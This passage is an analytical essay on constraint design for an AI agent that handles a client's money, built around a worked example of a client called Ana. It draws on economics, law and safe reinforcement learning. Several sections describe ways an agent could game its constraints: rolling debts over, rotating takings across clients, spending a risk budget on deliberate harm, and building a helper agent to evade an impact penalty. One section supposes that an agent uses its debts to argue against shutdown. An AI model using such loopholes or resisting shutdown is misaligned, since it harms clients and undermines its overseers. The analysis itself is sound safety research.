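Suppose each step is a day and costs are in dollars. An agent that may take only $1 from Ana today is also allowed to plan to take $152 from her on day 500. The plan passes on day 0, but it would fail if the same budget were applied afresh on day 499, when the cost would count as about $151. Reapplying the budget every day therefore catches the problem as long as the agent can still change its plan, but it comes too late if the agent signed a contract on day 1 that nobody can cancel.

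A budget of zero doesn't have this weakness, because 0.99^t never reaches zero and so any cost at any step breaks the limit. Designers can also discount the agent's rewards without discounting the harm it does. But in a run with no end, an undiscounted total may grow without limit, so they may use a long-run average instead:

limit of (C₀ + C₁ + … + C_{T−1}) / T ≤ d, as T goes to infinity.

Here Cₜ is the cost at step t. Any finite amount of harm adds nothing to this average in the limit. If the agent takes $1,000 from Ana once, the average cost is $1 a day after 1,000 days and a tenth of a cent after a million. In the limit it is zero, so the agent passes even with a budget of zero. The agent could also repeat the harm forever and still pass if it waited longer each time. If it takes $1,000 on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the average is 0.6 cents a day after a million days and again approaches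 zero.

An average over an endless run misses Ana's loss even if her shortfall is counted every day. An unpaid debt of $1,000 would keep the average at $1,000 only if she lived forever. Because she won't, her total loss is finite however badly the agent treats her, and its average falls to zero. An average over a fixed period is safer. Over a single year, taking $1,000 once averages $2.74 a day, which exceeds a budget of zero.

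### Paying one promise with another

Suppose the agent promised Ana the fair amount of $1,649. When the payment falls due, the agent pays nothing and promises her $2,718 in another two years. It then replaces that promise with one of $4,482, and so on. Using the same rates, the auditor finds each new promise worth exactly what the agent owed that day. The agent therefore passes every check with a margin of zero, even though Ana never receives a cent.

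So pricing promises carefully doesn't prevent rollover, in which a debtor replaces an old debt with a new one. The calculation goes wrong because the 20% default rate includes only missed payments, and the agent never misses one if a new promise counts as payment. If it intends to roll the debt over forever, the chance that Ana gets her money is zero, so the promise is worth nothing.

A final date solves this in principle. If the agent must owe nothing on date T, it can't use a promise that falls due after T. For debtors with no final date, economists use the no-Ponzi condition. Azizi, Canry and colleagues (2012), in *Are No-Ponzi Game and Transversality Conditions Relevant for Public Debt?*, describe it as a requirement that debt grow more slowly than the interest rate in the very long run. If D(t) is the debt at time t, the condition is

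limit of D(t) · e^(−rt) = 0, as t goes to infinity.

This means that the debtor's payments must have a present value equal to the original debt. Here are four ways of handling a $1,000 debt at 5% interest, leaving aside the risk of default:

| What Ana receives | Present value of all payments | No-Ponzi condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | Fails |
| $25 a year forever | $500 | Fails |
| $50 a year forever | $1,000 | Passes |
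| About $1 in the first year, rising by 4.9% a year forever | $1,000 | Passes |

The third plan passes although Ana never gets her $1,000 back, because interest paid forever is worth that much. Under the fourth, the payments she receives in the first 50 years have a present value of only $49, and nearly all the rest would arrive after her death.

An auditor also can't observe a limit, so no finite record proves a violation. An agent that has paid nothing for 20 years may still satisfy the condition by starting in year 21. Deigan's constraint has the same problem, because the verdict on an act depends on what the agent does later.

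Azizi and colleagues criticise the no-Ponzi condition for a different reason. They regard this infinite-horizon test as meaningless when a government's debt and its country's output both grow faster than the interest rate, because the government can then pay what is due at every date and still fail the test. In 40 years of data from OECD countries, they found that the no-Ponzi condition and a related condition on economic growth both held in only 24% of the cases they examined. They prefer that lenders limit credit in each period based on what the borrower can repay soon.

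A repeated test of that kind suits Ana better, though an agent deserves less leniency than a government. A government can repay by taxing a growing economy, but the agent in case B has only what it earns from her money. At each due date, the auditor could ask the agent to pay from its own funds or earnings, and give it no credit for a new promise.

In ordinary lending, creditors can stop a rollover by refusing to take part. *Rational Ponzi Games* (O'Connell and Zeldes, 1988) shows that a government can borrow and never repay any interest or principal only if it has an infinite number of lenders. No single lender would agree to hold such a debt forever. Ana never agreed to lend anything, so she can't protect herself by refusing.

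### New clients and a good record

An agent could also pay Ana with another client's money. Suppose that after two years it takes $1,649 from a second client to pay her, and promises that client $2,718 two years later. It repays the second client with money from a third, and so on. If new clients can supply at most $10,000 at a time, the scheme fails in year 10, when the agent owes $12,182. Ana and the next three clients get everything they were promised, and the fifth bears the loss.

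Charles Ponzi ran a scheme of this sort in Boston in 1920. He promised investors a 50% return within 90 days from trading international postal coupons. He couldn't make the trade work on a large scale, and paid early investors with money from later ones. Barlevy and Xavier (2025) write in *A Model of Charles Ponzi* that the detectives sent to investigate him were so impressed that they invested.

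In their model, passing checks can help such a fraud last longer. Investors don't know whether the person offering high returns has a real investment or is an imposter. In each period, an investigation has some chance of exposing an imposter. A scheme that survives looks more trustworthy, so people invest more in it. The imposter has a reason to repay early investors, because a good reputation attracts larger sums to steal. Eventually the debts outgrow the money that new investors can supply. The last investors know that no later investors will bail them out, but they invest because the scheme has lasted so long.

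Suppose Ana thinks the agent is equally likely to be sound or to be paying old debts with new ones, and that each yearly check has a 10% chance of exposing an agent of the second kind. Suppose also that agents of both kinds have paid on time throughout. After ten clean checks, she should think it 74% likely that the agent is sound. The increase comes entirely from the checks, because punctual payment doesn't distinguish the two kinds, and a check provides no evidence of soundness if the auditor never looks at where the money comes from.

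Barlevy and Xavier find that a fraud of this kind can start only if the probability of detection is low, and that in their model, enforcement prevents it better than educating investors does. For agents, this suggests tracing each repayment to its source. If the auditor had done so, it would have noticed in year 2 that Ana's $1,649 came from another client, eight years before anyone lost money permanently.

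### The agent as debtor

Using a default rate of 20% means treating default as a chance event, equally likely at any time. An AI agent can fail to pay for reasons that don't fit this assumption well. Its operator may replace the model, retrain it so that it no longer pursues the same plan, or pause it when the payment is due. The agent may also run out of money.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes a defendant who disappears from one who is insolvent, which earlier writers on the economics of accidents had often treated as the same problem. The two need different remedies. A larger award can make up for a low chance of finding whoever is responsible, just as a larger penalty can make up for infrequent checks, but it doesn't help if the person responsible has no money. Ana can still be repaid after an agent is retired if the operator recorded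 the debt and can pay it, whereas an agent that is still running but has an empty account can't repay her.

Some agents now hold money directly. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, describes systems in which a language model controls a digital wallet and makes payments without a human approving each one. It also repeats a claim by the designers of a proposed payment standard that agents on one platform made over $3 million in transactions with each other without any escrow or way to verify the work. Nobody has audited that figure. If an agent's wallet is the only source of repayment, a creditor needs to know what is in it and who could withdraw money after the agent stops running.

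Default is also more likely after serious harm. Suppose an operator has $100,000. In 99 out of 100 incidents, its agents wrongly take $1,000 from one client, but in the other, a shared fault makes them take $1,000 from each of 1,000 clients. The operator can pay in full after each small incident, but after the large one it owes $1 million and can pay each client only $100. An auditor who counted incidents would estimate a default rate of 1%, even though 91% of the clients who lost money recover only a tenth of it.

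Large harms can also stop an agent from working off its debts. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note that a regulator may suspend an organisation's use of agents if the organisation can't say who is legally responsible for them. They also report that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including a July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state asked for civil penalties and an injunction. Penalties generally leave less money for other claims, and an injunction can stop the activity that would have earned more. A small operator with far less money than OpenAI might never pay Ana if it faced both.

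Keeping the promise should therefore not depend on the agent. If the operator records the debt outside the model and gives its bank a standing instruction to pay Ana on the due date, replacing or pausing the agent won't delay her payment. The account could still be empty on that date, so some people want the money held in escrow or guaranteed by a bond beforehand.

### When the debt exceeds the debtor's assets

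A debtor with little money also has less reason to avoid causing harm. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats liability for $100,000 the same as liability for $30,000, since they can't lose more than they have. A person is judgment proof if they can't pay the full amount a court might award.

Suppose an operator's agent has a 5% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, and a $2,000 safeguard would cut this to 1%. The safeguard prevents $4,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But if the operator has only $30,000 in assets, it can't pay more than that in compensation. The safeguard then saves the operator only 4% of $30,000, or $1,200, so the operator doesn't buy it.

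The legal rule affects how much an operator must own before the safeguard pays for itself. Under strict liability, the operator is liable for any harm its agent causes, however careful it was, and it needs assets of at least $50,000. Under a negligence rule, an operator that takes proper care owes nothing, so buying the safeguard removes the whole 5% risk of losing its assets, and $40,000 is enough. Shavell proves that, in general, injurers take proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence than under strict liability. The disadvantage for Ana is that a careful operator owes her nothing under negligence, even if its agent empties her account.

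Voluntary insurance doesn't solve the problem. Full cover for a 5% chance of a $100,000 loss costs $5,000 at a fair price, but $3,500 of that covers the $70,000 that the operator couldn't have paid anyway. In Shavell's model, an injurer who cares only about expected profit buys no cover if its assets are below the possible harm. The agent in case A chose its plans by expected profit, so an agent like it would not insure itself unless required to.

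Shavell (2005) argues in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that both policies can improve decisions about whether to undertake a harmful activity and how much care to take. But they may exclude people with few assets from worthwhile activities. Compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and weakens it if they can't. An insurer could easily confirm that an AI agent has a payment limit, but would find it harder to judge how thoroughly the operator tested the agent.

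Operators can also make themselves judgment proof on purpose. They can place each agent in a separate company with few assets, or borrow heavily against those assets so that lenders have first claim on whatever is left. Paying victims before lenders would weaken the second tactic and give lenders a reason to look into, before lending, what the agent might do.

### Who legally owes Ana the money

No legal system yet treats an AI agent as a person who can owe a debt. According to Blycha and colleagues, Wyoming and the Marshall Islands recognise some organisations run through software, but their laws give legal status to the organisation and not to any autonomous system in it. An agent's promise is therefore worth something to Ana in court only if it binds a person or company.

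Courts and tribunals have held companies responsible for their software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for what it told a customer. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court held a company to the consequences of trades its algorithm made, whether or not any human had foreseen them.

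English law points in the same direction. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is a statement by a group of lawyers on unintentional harms. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises its view as being that existing contract and tort law will govern most cases. Society for Computers and Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce saw no need for a special liability regime. Unlike England, the EU has adopted an AI Act and revised its product liability rules, which Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) describes as a difference in regulatory philosophy.

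Ana may have a stronger legal claim based on the taking of her money than on the promise to repay it. A contract normally requires both sides to agree, and she never agreed to wait two years for repayment. If the agent acted for the operator, she could probably demand her $1,000 from the operator at once, although the details would depend on the country and on her agreement with the operator.

The position is less certain when several companies are involved, such as the model's developer, the business deploying it and the customer instructing it. Blycha and colleagues quote the registration statement for Anthropic's planned share offering, in which Anthropic tells investors it is "unclear whether, and under what circumstances" an agent's actions could bind the user or the business deploying it. Anthropic also warns that it may face claims over harm its agents cause on their own, even if a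 customer configured or supervised them. Some banks have begun blocking outside agents from customer accounts, partly because there is no agreement on who is liable when an agent goes wrong.

Blycha and colleagues use this uncertainty to argue for a legal registry and control system they designed, so they have an interest in emphasising the gap. But they also make an argument about deterrence that doesn't depend on that proposal. A penalty after the event, they argue, has no demonstrated effect on what an agent does next, because it falls on the person responsible for the agent. The law can therefore influence an agent mainly by giving its operator a reason to change it.

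One alternative, attributed to Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, is to make agents legal persons with assets that courts could use to satisfy judgments. This would make clear who owed the money, but it could leave Ana worse off. If only the agent were liable, its operator could give it $100 and let it take on debts of $100,000.

### Debts as an argument against shutdown

Outstanding debts might also give an operator, or the agent itself, an argument for keeping the agent running, though this is speculation rather than observed behaviour. Suppose an operator owes clients $50,000 and has $20,000. If it shuts the agent down now, each client recovers 40 cents on the dollar. If the agent continues for a year, it has a 50% chance of earning enough to pay everyone and a 50% chance of losing the $20,000. Continuing gives the clients $25,000 on average, so some of them might reasonably support it.

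However, the operator bears little of the risk, because its $20,000 effectively belongs to its creditors already. The argument also gets stronger as debts grow. An agent whose reward depended on staying in operation might have a reason to take more money from clients and delay repayment, so that shutting it down would seem to hurt the people it owed.

The argument is much weaker if the operator is legally responsible and has enough money, because the debt remains after the agent stops and someone else can pay it. The argument is strongest when the agent's future earnings are the only source of repayment, but then the promise was never worth the full amount promised. If the clients still want to take the chance, an independent administrator could let the agent finish its existing investments, forbid it to take money from anyone else, and keep the power to stop it at any time.

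## What does a constraint at every moment rule out?

A constraint at every moment stops the agent from borrowing Ana's money between audits, but it also blocks some plans that would leave her much better off. Suppose the agent can have her flat insulated. The work costs her $100 a month for three months and then cuts her heating bill by $200 a month for ten months. If her welfare in a month is the money she has to spend that month, and one unit is $100, her margin is −1 for three months and +2 for ten. The total is

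(−1) × 3 + 2 × 10 = 17,

so she gains $1,700. An end-state check in month 13 finds a margin of +2 and accepts the plan, while the trajectory constraint rejects it in month 1. The size of the loss makes no difference. A plan that cost her one cent in the first month and earned her $10,000 in the second would fail too.

### Surgery, roadworks and people already short

A knee operation follows the same pattern as the insulation project, with some weeks of pain followed by years of easier walking. Urgent surgery is more likely to satisfy the constraint if the baseline is how the patient would have fared without the operation. Someone with a burst appendix gets worse every day, so surgery soon leaves them better off than they would have been. But if they are worse off on the first day of recovery than they would have been that day without surgery, the constraint forbids the operation even though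 it saves their life.

The people who lose from roadworks are not always the people who gain. Suppose each driver loses 10 minutes a day for 60 days, then saves 5 minutes a day once the work ends. A driver breaks even 120 days later. One who moves away after only 30 days of savings has lost 450 minutes overall, so the project also fails a net-result rule unless someone compensates the people who leave.

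If a person is already below the baseline when the agent starts, every plan breaks the constraint. Suppose the baseline is a stated minimum balance of $1,000 and Ana has $700. Her margin is −$300 before the agent does anything, so the constraint gives the agent no reason to prefer a plan that repays the shortfall tomorrow over one that takes her remaining $700.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) calls a state infeasible if it is unsafe whatever policy the agent follows, and guarantees safety only from feasible starting states. That would leave Ana unprotected when she is most short of money. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024), an agent in an infeasible state stops pursuing reward and tries to keep future violations as small as possible.

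*FAITH* (2026) sorts starting states by peak harm, the worst violation anywhere on the path. Like the lowest margin, peak harm ignores how long a loss lasts, so the agent should minimise Ana's total future shortfall instead. The barrier inequality from control theory, h(t+1) ≥ (1 − η)·h(t), also helps. With η = 0.2, a margin of −$300 must rise to at least −$240 on the next step and −$192 on the one after, provided the agent has the money to raise it.

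If the baseline is instead what Ana would have had without the agent, her margin starts at zero and there is usually a way for the agent to comply. The agent then has no duty to lift her above $700, because it didn't cause the shortfall.

### Caps on the loss

One way to admit the insulation project is to allow small losses. A cap on depth might require a margin of at least −1 at all times. A cap on depth times duration would limit the total shortfall, which is 1 × 3 = 3 for the insulation project. Each cap permits some plans that the other forbids:

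| Ana's margin | End-state check | Every moment | Depth of at most 1 | Total shortfall of at most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for three months, then +2 for ten | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| −3 for one month, then +2 for twelve | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| −1 for four months, then +2 for nine | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| −1 for thirteen months | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Using the two caps together prevents both the deep loss and the endless one, but neither cap requires that Ana gain anything. If the agent took $100 a month from her for three months and kept it, her margin would be −1 for those three months and then zero. The agent would pass both caps and the end-state check in month 13, even though Ana would be $300 poorer.

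An agent with many clients can turn this into a steady income. Suppose it has 1,000 clients and the caps reset each year. It divides the clients into four groups of 250 and takes $100 a month from each client in one group for three months, then moves to the next group. It collects $25,000 a month, or $300,000 a year, without exceeding the caps for any client. Adding a cap on the total shortfall across all clients, set at 3 units times the number of clients, wouldn't stop it, because their combined loss equals that cap.

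Requiring each client's margins to add up to at least zero by a fixed date would stop the agent from keeping the money. The agent could still use each client's money for free for a few months, so the requirement should include a return for the wait. The caps also have to limit the total that all agents take from a client, not just the amount each agent takes. Otherwise ten agents could each take $100 from Ana in the same month and stay within their limits, leaving her $1,000 short.

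### Consent and payment in advance

Ana could also choose the caps herself. She might agree to lose up to $100 a month for three months in return for the expected savings. After the three months, the agent would have to stop, pay her or ask again. As with surgery, this works only if she understands the risks, and an agent that earns a fee from the project has a reason to describe it favourably.

Consent is much harder to get from a crowd. If each of the 10,000 drivers has a 99.9% chance of agreeing to the roadworks, independently of the others, the chance that they all agree is about 1 in 22,000. A city that needed everyone's consent would almost never repair a road. A vote would remove the need for unanimity, but the drivers who lost would still be worse off without having agreed.

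Payment in advance can satisfy the strict constraint without any exception. Suppose the agent's operator gives Ana $100 at the start of each of the three months, then takes back $30 a month for the next ten from what the insulation saves her. Her margin is zero for three months and +$170 for ten. Unlike money in escrow, the payments reach her before she needs them. But her repayments must come only out of the savings, or she would fall below her baseline if the insulation didn't work.

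This moves the risk to the operator. The operator puts up $300 and could recover at most $2,000, the whole of the savings, so it breaks even on average if the chance of success is 15%.

For losses that aren't financial, the payment has to be worth as much to the person as what they lose, at the time they lose it. Paying each driver $3 for each day of delay would cost $1.8 million over the 60 days. That may be enough for most of them, but not for someone who loses a job by arriving late. The city can't easily identify such people in advance, and if it asks drivers how much the delay will harm them, they have a reason to exaggerate. If the measure counts pain separately from money, the knee operation still breaks the constraint, however much the patient is paid.

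### Why certainty is unavailable

Even an agent that never plans a loss may cause one by mistake. If the chance of a violation is 0.1% at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

To bring this down to 1%, the chance at each step has to be about 0.001%, a hundred times lower. A literal constraint at every moment requires that chance to be zero. An agent with access to Ana's account can hardly meet that standard. Switching the agent off doesn't always help, because she may be relying on it to pay her rent.

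The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose violations still make up 0.1% of all steps but come in runs of 100, because the agent misunderstands an instruction and repeats the mistake. Runs then start about once every 100,000 steps, so a stretch of 1,000 steps has only about a 1% chance of including one. The average number of violations is the same as when they are independent, but they fall on a few clients.

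Tests of language model agents suggest that failures cluster. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested agents in 180 scenarios in which an attacker adapted to their behaviour. Agents behaved unsafely in 43.3% of cases with a limit of four turns and in 49.4% with a limit of ten. If every turn carried the same independent risk, the four-turn rate would imply a ten-turn rate of about 76%. Some conversations ended before the limit, which explains part of the gap between 76% and 49.4%. The rise was larger in scenarios designed to test instability over long tasks, from 62.9% to 80.0%, so the risk per step also seems to depend on the kind of work.

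One way to allow for this is to let the risk depend on what the agent has already done. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes the state of an agent by the data it has accessed, the capabilities it has used and whether its actions are reversible. It then calculates the chance of an eventual violation from the chances of moving between states.

A small example shows how. Suppose an agent doing ordinary work has a 10% chance of finishing at each step and a 2% chance of gaining access to Ana's account. Once it has access, it has a 5% chance of causing a loss at each step and a 15% chance of returning to ordinary work. Otherwise it stays where it is. If a is the chance of an eventual loss from ordinary work and b is the chance once the agent has access, then

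a = (2/12)·b and b = (5 + 15a)/20,

which gives a ≈ 5% and b ≈ 29%. An overseer who steps in when the agent gains access therefore acts before any loss, at the moment when the danger rises sixfold.

### Risk budgets for a whole run

Since zero risk is out of reach, a designer can set a small limit δ on the chance that Ana's margin is ever negative:

P(lowest margin during the run < 0) ≤ δ.

*Trajectory Optimization Under Stochastic Dynamics Leveraging Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2025) defines a robot's risk as the probability that the worst point on its path violates the constraint. A limit on that probability covers the whole run, so adding steps doesn't increase the total risk allowed.

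To make decisions step by step, the agent has to divide this budget. The usual method relies on Boole's inequality, which *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses in a controller. By this inequality, the chance that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. If the risks at all steps add up to no more than 1%, the risk of the whole run is also no more than 1%.

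*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) treats risk as a resource to allocate where it is most useful, an idea it traces to Ono and Williams (2008). Under a total risk limit of 1% over 1,000 steps, the agent could take a 0.5% risk on one large transfer and a 0.0005% risk on each of the other 999 steps. The method is cautious because it uses Boole's inequality, which bounds the total risk by adding up the risks of the steps. For 1,000 steps at 0.1% each, the bound is 100%, while the true risk is 63% if the steps are independent. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) compares this bound with a direct calculation of the risk of the whole path, which avoids the excess caution.

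A designer can also combine a risk budget with a cap on total loss. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) requires the discounted loss over a run to stay below a cap d with probability at least 1 − δ. Its method works backwards from the end of the run to fill in a table with the chance of exceeding the cap for each state, time and amount of the cap left. Suppose the insulation work has lasted two months and Ana has one unit of her cap of 3 left. If there is a 10% chance that the work will run into a fourth month, the table entry is 10%. A plan that starts from there fails the requirement if δ is 1%.

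Lu and Yi round budgets down and costs up, and where the agent is unsure how the world works, they assume the most dangerous possibility that fits the data. They prove that the safety part of the data requirement for certifying a plan grows with the inverse square of the margin between the plan's risk and the limit δ, so halving the margin quadruples that part. They also prove that no method of this type can do much better.

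For language model agents, *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) checks each step against the remaining risk budget. If the estimated risk is below the budget, the step goes ahead. If the two are equal, the step goes ahead and the workflow then stops. If the risk is higher, the system rejects the step, returns to the state before it and tries another action. Stopping can cause harm. If the budget ran out after two months of insulation work, Ana would have paid $200 without getting any savings.

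A risk budget can also let a controller cause harm on purpose. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. The controller has two actions, one with a cost of 0 that always fails and one with a cost of 1 that succeeds half the time. If it must succeed at least 25% of the time, the lowest-cost policy is to flip a coin between them. In half of all runs, the controller then deliberately chooses the action that always fails, because this lowers its average cost. A simulated delivery robot that had to succeed 60% of the time similarly gave up on the delivery in some runs.

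An agent with a 1% risk budget could likewise use it by picking one client in a hundred at random and taking their $1,000. Schmid and colleagues remove the incentive by minimising the cost of safe runs only, so failing no longer lowers the cost. In their example, the controller can then choose the better action every time and succeed in half of all runs, at no extra cost by the new measure. The robot's average cost on successful deliveries fell from 21.8 to 19.7. Ana's agent could similarly be given no credit for profit in any run in which a client was short. Schmid and colleagues consider the ordinary method acceptable when violations are minor and reversible, such as an office being a few degrees too warm.

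### How the baseline shapes repair

Researchers who worked on impact measures (penalties for side effects) between 2018 and 2020 met the problem of strictness early on. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. A rule that the agent must always be able to restore the starting state forbids breaking eggs, however much anyone wants the omelette. The paper therefore replaces the rule with a penalty, and the agent receives

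task reward − β · (distance between the actual state and a baseline state),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent breaks the eggs but walks around a vase that it could have knocked over to save a few seconds.

The agent's later behaviour depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the state at the start, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people make. In one test world, it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. The initial inaction baseline, which is how the world would be if the agent had done nothing from the start, removes this incentive. However, the agent described earlier put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt under this same baseline.

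Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent pays no further penalty and has no reason to put it back. Their penalty is

sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could achieve goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. In their small test worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to discourage side effects.

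In case A, the two baselines give the agent different incentives to repay Ana. Suppose the penalty is the difference in her balance. Under the initial baseline, the penalty is $1,000 for every day that the money is missing, so the agent has a reason to return it. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty is $1,000 on the 3rd and nothing afterwards, as under the daily measure of harm from Richens and colleagues. If the penalty covers changes in both directions, as in the formula from Turner and colleagues, returning the money on the 28th adds another $1,000, so the stepwise baseline, which stops the agent from putting the vase back, also discourages it from repaying Ana.

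The stepwise baseline also has trouble with delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, its breaking is part of the baseline. Researchers dealt with this by predicting, after each action, what would happen if the agent then did nothing, and penalizing the predicted damage immediately. But this removes the reward for preventing the damage later. Lindner and colleagues repeat an example from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind may then knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door.

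Krakovna and colleagues proposed keeping the initial baseline, which rewards closing the door, and adding a reward that lasts as long as the task stays done. The agent would then lose reward if it put the rescued vase back. Lindner and colleagues objected that the added reward might be large enough for the agent to ignore new side effects, that some tasks have no clear point of completion, and that an agent that earns reward for as long as it runs has a reason to resist shutdown. They concluded in 2021 that offsetting was still an unsolved problem. A no-worse-off rule avoids part of that problem, because it compares people's welfare and doesn't count an improvement as harm.

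Offsetting planned in advance is harder to classify. Suppose that on the 3rd the agent takes Ana's $1,000 and sets up an automatic transfer to return it on the 28th. This could be seen as a single action with no lasting effect, or as a harm with a built-in repair. A penalty based on her predicted balance 30 days ahead would be zero, because that balance matches the baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* compares discounted averages over all future steps. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, 25 days without $1,000 count as a loss of about $222. But if the automatic transfer returned $1,300, the later gain would completely offset that loss. Forbidding every planned offset isn't a good solution either, because the insulation project depends on one.

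A penalty based on what an agent could do may also make the agent time-inconsistent, meaning that its preferences at one time conflict with its preferences at another. Suppose an agent pays $1 for every account that it gains or loses the ability to reach. The quickest way to do a job takes it through a bank's system that briefly gives it access to 50 accounts, so it would pay $50 on entering and $50 on leaving. It would rather pay the bank $10 beforehand to block its access. It never intended to touch those accounts, so the $10 protects nobody and only lowers the agent's penalty. The restriction is harmless here, but an agent that can lower its penalty by changing its own options may find worse ways to do so.

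*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes an agent that builds a second agent and then does nothing. The first agent's own state then always matches the stepwise baseline, so its penalty is zero whatever the second agent does. A commenter replied that predicting the future at the moment of creation would penalize the first agent for the second agent's later actions. The answer was that this one penalty might still be smaller than the penalties for doing the work itself. On a winding road, for instance, the car crashes if the agent does nothing at a bend, so the agent may be penalized every time it turns the wheel.

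According to the same post, a helper makes no difference if the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted and the penalty measures facts about the world instead of the agent's own abilities. Ana's welfare margin measures a fact about the world, so if a second agent takes her $1,000, she is $1,000 below her baseline, just as she would be if the first agent had taken it.

### Low impact after 2020

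Later work keeps some of these ideas, but they remain difficult to apply outside simple test worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that impact measures require an agent to observe the state of its environment, which is rarely possible in complex, open-ended settings. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the stepwise inaction baseline, but penalises only negative effects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that earlier measures protect the agent's own options. It first limits harm to the people the agent serves, then uses other goals only to choose among the remaining actions.

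Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes low impact part of a design for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. The agent has five separate goals in order of priority:

1. Wait for human approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a sufficiently large breach of a safety goal. The fourth goal extends the penalty from Turner and colleagues to agents that can't observe everything, by comparing what the agent believes before and after an action. But ranking this goal above the task brings back the omelette problem. If one of the options to preserve is having whole eggs, the agent can't break them for any reward. An irreversible step also counts as a failure in the proof, even when a human has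 approved it.

Nayebi also limits the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step at any time in a run of T rounds. The limit depends on errors in learning and planning, multiplied by a factor that grows with the length of the run:

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1).

With γ = 0.99, this factor is about 170 for 100 rounds and 2.3 million for 1,000. The errors would therefore have to be extremely small to keep the risk over a long run below 1%. The results are mathematical, and Nayebi leaves it to future work to extend them to agents that use tools for hours at a time.
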